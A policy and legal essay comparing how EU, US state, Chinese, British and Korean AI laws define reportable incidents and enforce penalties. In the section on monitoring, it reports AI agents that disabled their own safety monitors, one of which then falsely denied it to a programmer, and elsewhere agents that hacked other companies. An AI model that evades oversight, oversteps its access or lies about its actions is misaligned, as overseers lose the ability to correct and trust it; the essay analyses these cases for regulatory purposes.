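OpenAI's practice doesn't settle this. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a formal report on an incident that caused no damage. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company had sent no formal report on another event, "RubyGems". Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

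The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other companies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the investigation as the first test of the rules. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One possible objection to applying it is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research before putting them on the market. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

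Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face attack reportable in the EU, and they note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. Under the Californian official's interpretation, the company didn't have to report the attack in its home state.

### Stolen weights

Once thieves have a copy of a model's weights, they can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Yet under the frontier laws, unauthorised access to the weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". However capable the model is, its developer has nothing to report under this clause until someone is hurt as a result.

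Even then, the connection might be impossible to prove. Suppose a gang steals a model's weights in March. In November someone uses AI to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. A stolen copy runs on the gang's own machines and leaves no record with the developer, so investigators may never learn which model the attackers used. Even if the theft led to the death, nobody could then show that the developer had to report it.

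The Code of Practice treats the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories should report within days even if no one is injured. Article 3(49) doesn't mention theft, so a developer that hadn't signed the Code could argue that a theft without injury isn't a serious incident. The AI Office might answer that the weights are property worth billions and that losing control of them is "serious harm to property", to which the developer would reply that it still has the original weights.

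China relies on the incident rules in its older Cybersecurity Law, under which a break-in at a developer can count whatever the thieves take.

The American frontier laws address theft to some extent. Under California's text, which AGORA reproduces, a large developer's safety framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, and the developer must follow that framework. A theft might therefore show that the developer had not followed its framework, but the state would first have to find out about the theft.

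Arnold and Llerena want developers to report stolen weights even if nobody has been harmed, as the July 2025 draft of S.B. 53 would have required. The best argument for the injury condition is probably that "unauthorized access" is broad enough to include an engineer who opens a file without the right permission, and a state agency doesn't need to hear about that. But legislators could have excluded the engineer by limiting the clause to weights that someone copies out or changes. Such incidents should be rare, so reporting them wouldn't burden companies much.

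### Help with a weapon before anyone is hurt

Help with a biological weapon is the only one of the nine failures that the frontier laws clearly cover. A large developer must assess beforehand whether its model could give such help and explain how it would reduce the danger. The EU's rules on advanced models and South Korea's Article 32 have much the same effect.

The American definition becomes less useful once the model has helped someone. The second kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The police arrested the amateur before he released the virus, so no such harm occurred, and the developer apparently has nothing to report.

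Timing can make this worse. Suppose the developer finds the conversation while the man is still growing the virus in his garage. California legislators wrote an emergency rule for situations like this one, where an incident poses an imminent risk of death. But the rule applies only to something that already meets their definition of a critical safety incident. Read literally, it doesn't require the developer to call anyone until the virus has hurt somebody. In practice almost any company would call the police, and a court would try hard to avoid that reading.

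China's rules on forbidden answers apply whatever the man does with the help. British law has no category of AI failure that covers the event.

### An agent that weakens its monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had interfered with its monitoring during internal coding jobs. The first switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), someone had told the agent not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, the second agent removed its monitor while copying code, then told a programmer it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also describes the denial. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off.

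In California, whether either agent's conduct is covered depends on the clause about a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring. The first agent probably falls outside it, since nobody has reported that it lied. The second agent made a false statement, but only after it had removed the monitor, so the lie wasn't the means of removing it. One could answer that the denial was meant to keep the monitor off, so the deception and the subversion were parts of the same act.

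It is also unclear whether the denial was a deceptive technique. OpenAI hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation. Language models also make false statements about their own work by mistake. If the law requires something like an intention to deceive, even the developer may not know whether it has an incident to report.

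The condition about catastrophic risk is another obstacle, because an agent that disables its monitor during a routine coding job hasn't brought anyone close to a disaster. But the same behavior in a more capable agent would remove the main way to notice one.

OpenAI published the two cases itself, but no report about these agents under any law is publicly known. People outside OpenAI and the state authorities can't easily tell whether the company filed one, because California exempts critical safety incident reports from public-records requests and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027.

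These events fit the EU Code's definition of loss of control fairly well, because the definition concerns people's ability to direct or shut down a model and lists deception as a possible cause. A signatory therefore has to consider them when it assesses its models. It probably doesn't have to report them as serious incidents, because they harmed nobody and weren't obviously a cybersecurity breach.

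### How broad the definition should be

Many of these differences come from a disagreement about what AI safety should mean. In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Work on all nine failures would qualify if an insult can be a harm.

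Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that many people in the field use "AI safety" differently, but they ask what the phrase should mean. They object to describing the field's goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems, and to treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. Both habits make work on bias, misinformation and privacy seem marginal, although it has the same purpose as work on loss of control. They would rather judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits than divide such efforts into two kinds arbitrarily.

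This argument is convincing for a field of research but applies less directly to a statute. A research field can include a project on hiring bias without requiring anyone to do anything, but a broad legal definition creates duties for companies and work for an authority with a limited budget. Judging each effort on its merits might even support a narrow law, if new duties did more good against biological weapons than against bias.

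#### Whether breadth distracts from catastrophe

Supporters of narrow definitions worry that an authority that receives too many reports will miss the important ones. The European Commission gives a similar reason for excluding small breaches of rights from its draft guidance. This could happen if the definition is loose enough. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million contained something that counted as deception, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, most of them about an agent that exaggerated how well it had tested some code.

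But an authority can sort reports by subject, and many useful definitions would produce far fewer reports than that. California alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of the company's agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Eighty short reports wouldn't overwhelm a state agency, and it would learn far more about catastrophic risk from them than it knows now.

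The frontier laws are also poor evidence that a narrow definition focuses attention on catastrophe. They exclude the insult, the job rejection and the deepfake, as their supporters wanted, but they also exclude stolen weights and, on the state's reading, the escape of an advanced model. People worried about catastrophe most want to know about those last two events. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes S.B. 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, and recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. S.B. 53 can't serve that purpose if most of the evidence falls below its threshold.

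#### Whether breadth chills speech

The worry about speech is strongest for a definition that forbids harmful output. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million health questions a month, and 100 of the answers injure someone. If the law punished every such error, the company's safest choice would be to answer no health questions. That would spare the 100 people, but others would never learn from the chatbot that their chest pain needed an ambulance, and some of them might die.

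China's binding rules come closest to a ban on false answers, though its standard also limits how often a chatbot may refuse permitted questions. In the United States, the First Amendment would make a broad ban very hard to defend.

A duty to report the 100 injuries would put much less pressure on the company to stay silent. It might still make the chatbot more cautious, because companies don't like reporting injuries, but it wouldn't make any particular sentence illegal. The objection about speech is therefore a good reason to keep prohibitions narrow, but a weaker one for reporting rules.

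#### Whether other law fills the gaps

People who want broad definitions point to the first five cases, in which somebody was insulted, injured, rejected or humiliated. The frontier laws cover none of these cases. Opponents usually reply that tort, consumer and discrimination law already apply. The man in hospital can sue for negligence, and the rejected woman can sue under federal employment law. Opponents argue that a separate AI definition would mostly repeat these rules, perhaps badly.

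General law can also cover events that an AI statute misses. The attack on Hugging Face may not have met the definition in S.B. 53, but California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The state alleges that the company failed to stop its agents from carrying out the attack and deceived the public about that and similar incidents.

This reply is fairly strong for the deepfake and self-harm cases, where the victim or the family knows what happened. It is weaker for the job rejection, because the woman may never suspect the program. The man who combined his medicines knows where the advice came from, but he may have trouble proving that the company was careless or that a chatbot's answer counts as a defective product.

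General law is weakest for failures without a victim. Nobody can sue for an injury when an agent switches off its monitor, and a company whose weights have been stolen is unlikely to take legal action over its own security. The Californian lawsuit also shows how slowly general law produces information. The attorney general's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", redacted documents and the company's own blog posts. These are allegations, and OpenAI may dispute them. But even if the state wins, it has spent months disputing facts that a reporting duty could have required OpenAI to disclose at the start.

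The reply about other laws therefore supports a law with a narrow subject and a low threshold of harm. Courts can deal with much of the harm to individuals, while frontier laws could concentrate on the theft of weights, escapes and weakened monitoring, which courts rarely hear about. Present frontier laws are narrow in subject, but in most cases they apply only after an injury, when other law would often apply anyway.

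Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the definition to the burden of the duty. A short report takes little effort, so it can have a broad definition, while the law can save narrow definitions for more demanding duties. The American recall rule works similarly, since a company must report a possible hazard long before the CPSC can order a refund. OpenAI has also moved in this direction. It opposed S.B. 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports the request.

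Choosing a lower threshold is difficult. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of information likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced biological or hacking abilities, and security failures. That standard is at least as vague as "serious", and a company would have to guess what would surprise a regulator. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the rule as it learns more. Vagueness also does less damage in a reporting rule than in a prohibition, because a company that can't decide whether an event counts can report it anyway.

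## What enforcement follows from each definition

An event or danger that meets a legal definition creates a duty for a company, usually to reduce a risk or report an incident. A report, a complaint or a news story may then lead an authority to investigate. The authority can order changes if it has that power, and it can seek a penalty if the company broke a duty.

If a warehouse robot ignores a stop command and breaks a worker's finger, California's S.B. 53 probably requires the developer of the frontier model controlling the robot to report the injury within 15 days. The law has no penalty for the injury itself, but a developer that misses the deadline risks a penalty of up to $1 million. It risks another if it never ran tests of the stop command that it promised in its published safety framework. The worker has to seek compensation under ordinary injury law.

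The other laws on advanced models are similar. They mostly punish a company for failing to publish, report or follow its own plans, and seldom for the harm itself. Laws on particular harms come closer to punishing the harm, though many also focus on missing safeguards or notices.

Where the table gives both a sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover, the limit is normally the higher of the two.

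| Regime | Enforcing body | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Right to sue under the law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, advanced models | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% | Consumer groups | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Mostly national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | €15 million or 3% | Consumer groups | December 2027 or August 2028 |
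| EU, banned practices | National authorities or AI Office | None | €35 million or 7% | Consumer groups | February 2025; sexual images since December 2026 |
| California S.B. 53 | Attorney general | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Only over retaliation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None | January 2027 |
| Illinois frontier law | Attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Only over retaliation | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
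| Colorado S.B. 26-189 | Attorney general | None | $20,000 per violation | None | January 2027 |
| Texas H.B. 149 | Attorney general | None | $200,000 per violation | None | January 2026 |
| California S.B. 243 (companions) | Injured users, through the courts | None | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Yes | January 2026 |
| New York's 2025 companion law | Attorney general | None | $15,000 per day | None | November 2025 |
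| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Federal prosecutors; Federal Trade Commission | None | Three years in prison; for websites, over $50,000 per violation | None | May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
| China, generative AI | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | No fixed time for forbidden output; 4 hours for larger network incidents | 10 million yuan; suspension | Ordinary civil claims | August 2023 |
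| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | None | £18 million or 10% | None | In stages from 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Science ministry | None | 30 million won | None | January 2026; fines from 2027 at the earliest |

### The AI Office's powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties in the EU since August 2025, but for the first year nobody could fine them. The AI Office gained formal powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents. If the documents aren't enough or its scientific panel issues an alert, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, with outside experts and access to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company can also offer commitments, which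 the Commission can make binding before it closes the case.

The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a company's practices with the company's staff. The formal powers are for when these talks aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum, €7.5 million or 1%, for a company that ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for those failures as for ignoring a serious risk. The lower figures come from Article 99, which concerns misleading information given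 to national authorities and certification bodies.

The Code of Practice sets these deadlines for a first report of a serious incident:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The company must then update its report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer that hasn't signed the Code has no fixed deadline, because the Act only requires it to report "without undue delay".

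#### Other parts of the AI Act

The Act's highest fines, €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for the practices that Article 5 bans, such as harmful manipulation and, since December, tools for making fake nudes. The AI Office enforces these bans when one company provides both the system and its underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). European Parliament researchers found that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for this work.

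The 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, so no authority can yet fine a company, such as the supplier of a biased hiring program, for breaching them.

The AI Act gives an injured person no claim for damages, although anyone can complain to the authorities, and consumer organisations can sue on behalf of groups of consumers. A separate EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under this directive, a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination, so a rejected job applicant can't use it to claim compensation.

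### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to more than 30 companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), so they look more like routine supervision than an accusation.

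OpenAI and Anthropic received more pointed requests in October because their agents had broken into other organisations during the summer. Constantin reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered those documents insufficient. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

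On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the AI Office had not announced formal proceedings, ordered any model off the market or fined anyone.

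The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on sale. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Article 55 partly supports this theory because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The companies could reply that a general duty can't override a specific exemption. Neither reading is obviously wrong, and a court may have to choose between them.

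#### Whether the office has enough staff

The AI Office has 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed adding 38 more people, if the EU's 2027 budget allows. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

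Staff numbers matter because much of the evidence comes from the companies. An open letter that Uuk summarises points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example by verifying test results, and then, where necessary, to carry out evaluations, order withdrawals and impose fines.

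Fines also carry political risk. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. This risk gives the Commission a reason to choose a strong first case, and perhaps to delay it.

### Deadlines and penalties in the American frontier laws

If the robot breaks the worker's finger on the morning of 1 March and the developer learns of it immediately, New York and Illinois will require a report by the morning of 4 March. California gives the developer until 16 March. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

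In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the limit will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Regardless of how many people its model hurts, a large developer can be penalized for not publishing a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework.

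The penalty clauses in California and Illinois apply only to *large* frontier developers, even though smaller ones must also report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue that hides an injury therefore violates S.B. 53 without facing its penalty. California could still try to use its general law on unlawful business practices against the company.

The penalties are small for the companies they target. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. If it expects to lose $20 million in sales by reporting an embarrassing incident, paying the $1 million penalty is cheaper than reporting, even if the state is certain to find out. Under a fine of 3% of revenue, or $600 million, hiding the incident would cost more on average than reporting it once the chance of discovery passed 1 in 30.

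This calculation leaves out other costs, such as lawsuits that investors and customers may bring against a company that hides an incident. Those costs depend on other laws, so they don't make the state penalties any stronger.

#### Illinois's audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. California and New York don't require such audits.

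The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its model is safe. Suppose one developer promises to test whether each of its models can help with biological weapons and misses one test, while another promises only to "consider" such tests and does so briefly. The auditor would report a deviation by the first developer but might report none by the second. Audits will make broken promises easier to find, but they also give developers a reason to promise less.

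The law requires a framework to cover certain subjects, such as the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the protection of unreleased model weights. A developer can write a weak section on weights but can't leave it out.

#### Whistleblowers

Authorities can rarely observe what happens inside a laboratory, so they may depend on employees to learn about unreported incidents. California protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that they reasonably believe their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The state protects other employees when they report violations of the law.

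Illinois protects whistleblowers and lets covered employees use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to DWT. New York's frontier law has no whistleblower rules, although general labour law gives employees there some protection. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential online whistleblowing tool for people who work with AI providers.

The definitions partly limit these protections. An engineer in California who worries about stolen weights has a clear case if she thinks the thieves could kill more than 50 people. If she thinks they will use the model for ordinary fraud, she has to show instead that her employer broke a law, such as the duty to follow its own security plan.

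### Complaints under S.B. 53

California had announced no penalty under S.B. 53 by early December 2026. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it had complied.

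The dispute depended on how to read a sentence that OpenAI had written, not on whether anyone had suffered harm or how dangerous the model was. This puts a regulator in an odd position, because the company chose the wording and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason within 30 days.

Holding a company to its own plan still has some advantages. Nobody knows exactly which safeguards a frontier model needs, and a statute that listed them might be out of date within a year, while a company's plan can change with the technology. Outsiders can also find violations by comparing two public documents, as the Midas Project tried to do. The weakness is that S.B. 53 doesn't say how good the plan has to be.

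The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI, over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, relies on an older state law against unfair competition. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but courts can count violations by the number of people affected. Misleading a million customers could therefore cost far more than the $1 million maximum for one violation of S.B. 53.

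### Penalties and private suits over particular harms

Laws on particular harms often have smaller penalties per violation, but some let victims sue. Under California's companion chatbot law, a user injured by an operator's violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The parents of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt himself could therefore sue without waiting for the attorney general, and could recover his medical costs if they showed that the operator had no proper protocol and that this caused the injury.

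Only the attorney general can enforce New York's 2025 companion law, with penalties of up to $15,000 per day. An operator that runs a companion for 100 days without a self-harm protocol could owe $1.5 million, even if no user mentions suicide.

In Texas, the attorney general must notify a company of a violation and give it 60 days to fix the problem and explain in writing how it did so before seeking a penalty. If the company fails, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one. An employer that deliberately used a program to exclude women from its shortlists might therefore escape a penalty by changing the program, if a court considered the violation curable. The excluded women can't sue under this law.

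Colorado's new law treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. A rejected applicant who never received the required explanation can complain to the attorney general but can't sue over the missing explanation.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes the harmful act more directly than any of these laws. Someone who publishes a fake nude faces up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a minor. In April 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under the Act. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act against websites that don't remove such images in time.

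### The Grok inquiries and Ofcom's limits

The best-known European cases about AI images fall under online platform laws, not AI laws. The Commission began investigating X over Grok in January 2026. The investigation was still open on 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) discussed what the Commission should conclude. The paper cites an estimate that Grok generated at least 23,000 sexualised images of children that spread on X.

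Even this case is largely about X's assessment of its own risks. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If the Commission agrees with her that Grok was part of X's service or closely related to it, it can penalise X for the missing assessment without tracing each image to a victim.

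The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide turnover, but imposing one can take years. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, X would receive preliminary findings about Grok in August 2028.

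In Britain, Ofcom opened its own investigation of X over Grok in January 2026 and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). The data protection regulator began a separate inquiry in February. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service in Britain.

In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 because its "nudification" site had no proper age checks. The fine didn't punish the fake nudes themselves, so an identical site with good age checks would have avoided it. Ignoring the regulator is a separate offence. In a case about an ordinary pornography site, Ofcom (2026) imposed fines of £700,000 for missing age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a request for information.

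Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, explains that Ofcom struggles to recover fines from foreign sites with no assets in Britain. Ofcom can't ask a court to block a site merely because its owner hasn't paid. If the site starts checking ages or blocks British users, the breach ends and Ofcom loses its grounds for a blocking order, even if the fine remains unpaid. Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom seek a blocking order for non-payment alone.

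### Suspension in China and the grace period in South Korea

In China, the main sanction is losing access to the market. If a provider launches a chatbot without the required security assessment and filing, or the chatbot keeps producing forbidden content, the authorities can order the provider to correct the problem and suspend the service. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, a company that fails to stop illegal content can also be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases.

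A month's suspension would usually hurt a large company much more than that fine, and it comes much faster than a European investigation. The Cyberspace Administration said that in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents that broke the rules.

Developers can also go to prison for what their chatbots write. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, to four years and 18 months respectively for producing obscene material for profit. They appealed. An American court would have to consider whether the First Amendment protected much of that material, since fictional sex between adults is often legal in the United States. When a law defines harm by output, as in this case, prosecutors need the chat logs but don't have to show that a user was injured.

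South Korea's penalties are much lighter. Its AI Basic Act sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000, for companies that don't tell users they are dealing with AI, lack a required local representative or disobey an order from the science ministry. A developer that skips the risk assessment for a high-performance model can therefore be fined only after the ministry discovers the omission and the developer disobeys an order to comply.

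The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so the first can't come before late January 2027. Until then, it intends to investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. The delay gives small companies time to learn what the vague terms mean, but it does little for large developers, who could afford lawyers from the start and would hardly be affected by a $20,000 fine.

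### Federal pre-emption of the state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a state law that conflicts with it. As of December 2026, Congress hasn't passed a law that pre-empts the state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to look for ways to withhold some federal funding from states with burdensome ones. The order can't repeal a state law, so the department still has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with existing federal law, burdens trade between states too heavily or violates the Constitution. In April 2026, the department joined xAI's case against Colorado's 2024 law, which the state's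 legislators then replaced.

The frontier laws would be harder to attack on the grounds used against Colorado, because they don't concern discrimination. A First Amendment challenge might be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social networks to report how they moderated hate speech and disinformation. A developer could similarly argue that a state can't force it to publish opinions about catastrophe. California would answer that a company's description of its own safety tests is factual product information, which states have more freedom to require.

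Illinois's governor signed his state's law in July despite the administration's strong opposition. All three states have prepared for a federal law. According to DWT, a developer can comply by meeting a substantially equivalent federal standard if the state designates one, but Illinois will accept only a standard with audits at least as rigorous as its own. This differs from pre-emption because each state decides whether the federal standard is good enough.

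Federal legislation could also be stricter than the state laws. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Under that bill, hiding an incident for 30 days could cost $7.5 million, compared with $1 million in California. The bill isn't law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a new statute would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

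### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. As Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity.

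The nonprofits chose a law that doesn't define AI safety. They couldn't have used S.B. 53, which only the attorney general can enforce and which doesn't forbid anyone to build a dangerous model. The law they chose uses the term "unfair", which has no threshold of 50 casualties or list of weapons, so a judge can consider dangers that S.B. 53 leaves out. It also lets private plaintiffs seek an order to stop a practice, which matters more to the nonprofits than money.

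Since 2004, a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property because of an unfair practice, and a possible future catastrophe hasn't yet cost a nonprofit anything. The nonprofits could rely on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision accepting that an organisation can be harmed when it has to spend resources responding to a practice. They would still have to show that they spent the money because of these companies' conduct, and not just to prepare their lawsuit.

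The companies will probably also argue that California's legislators considered this danger and chose transparency over a ban. Courts don't allow a claim of unfairness against conduct that another statute clearly permits. The nonprofits can reasonably answer that S.B. 53 requires disclosures from frontier developers without declaring their models lawful. Even so, a judge may be reluctant to halt an entire industry under a law that people normally use against false advertising. The court hasn't ruled on these arguments yet.
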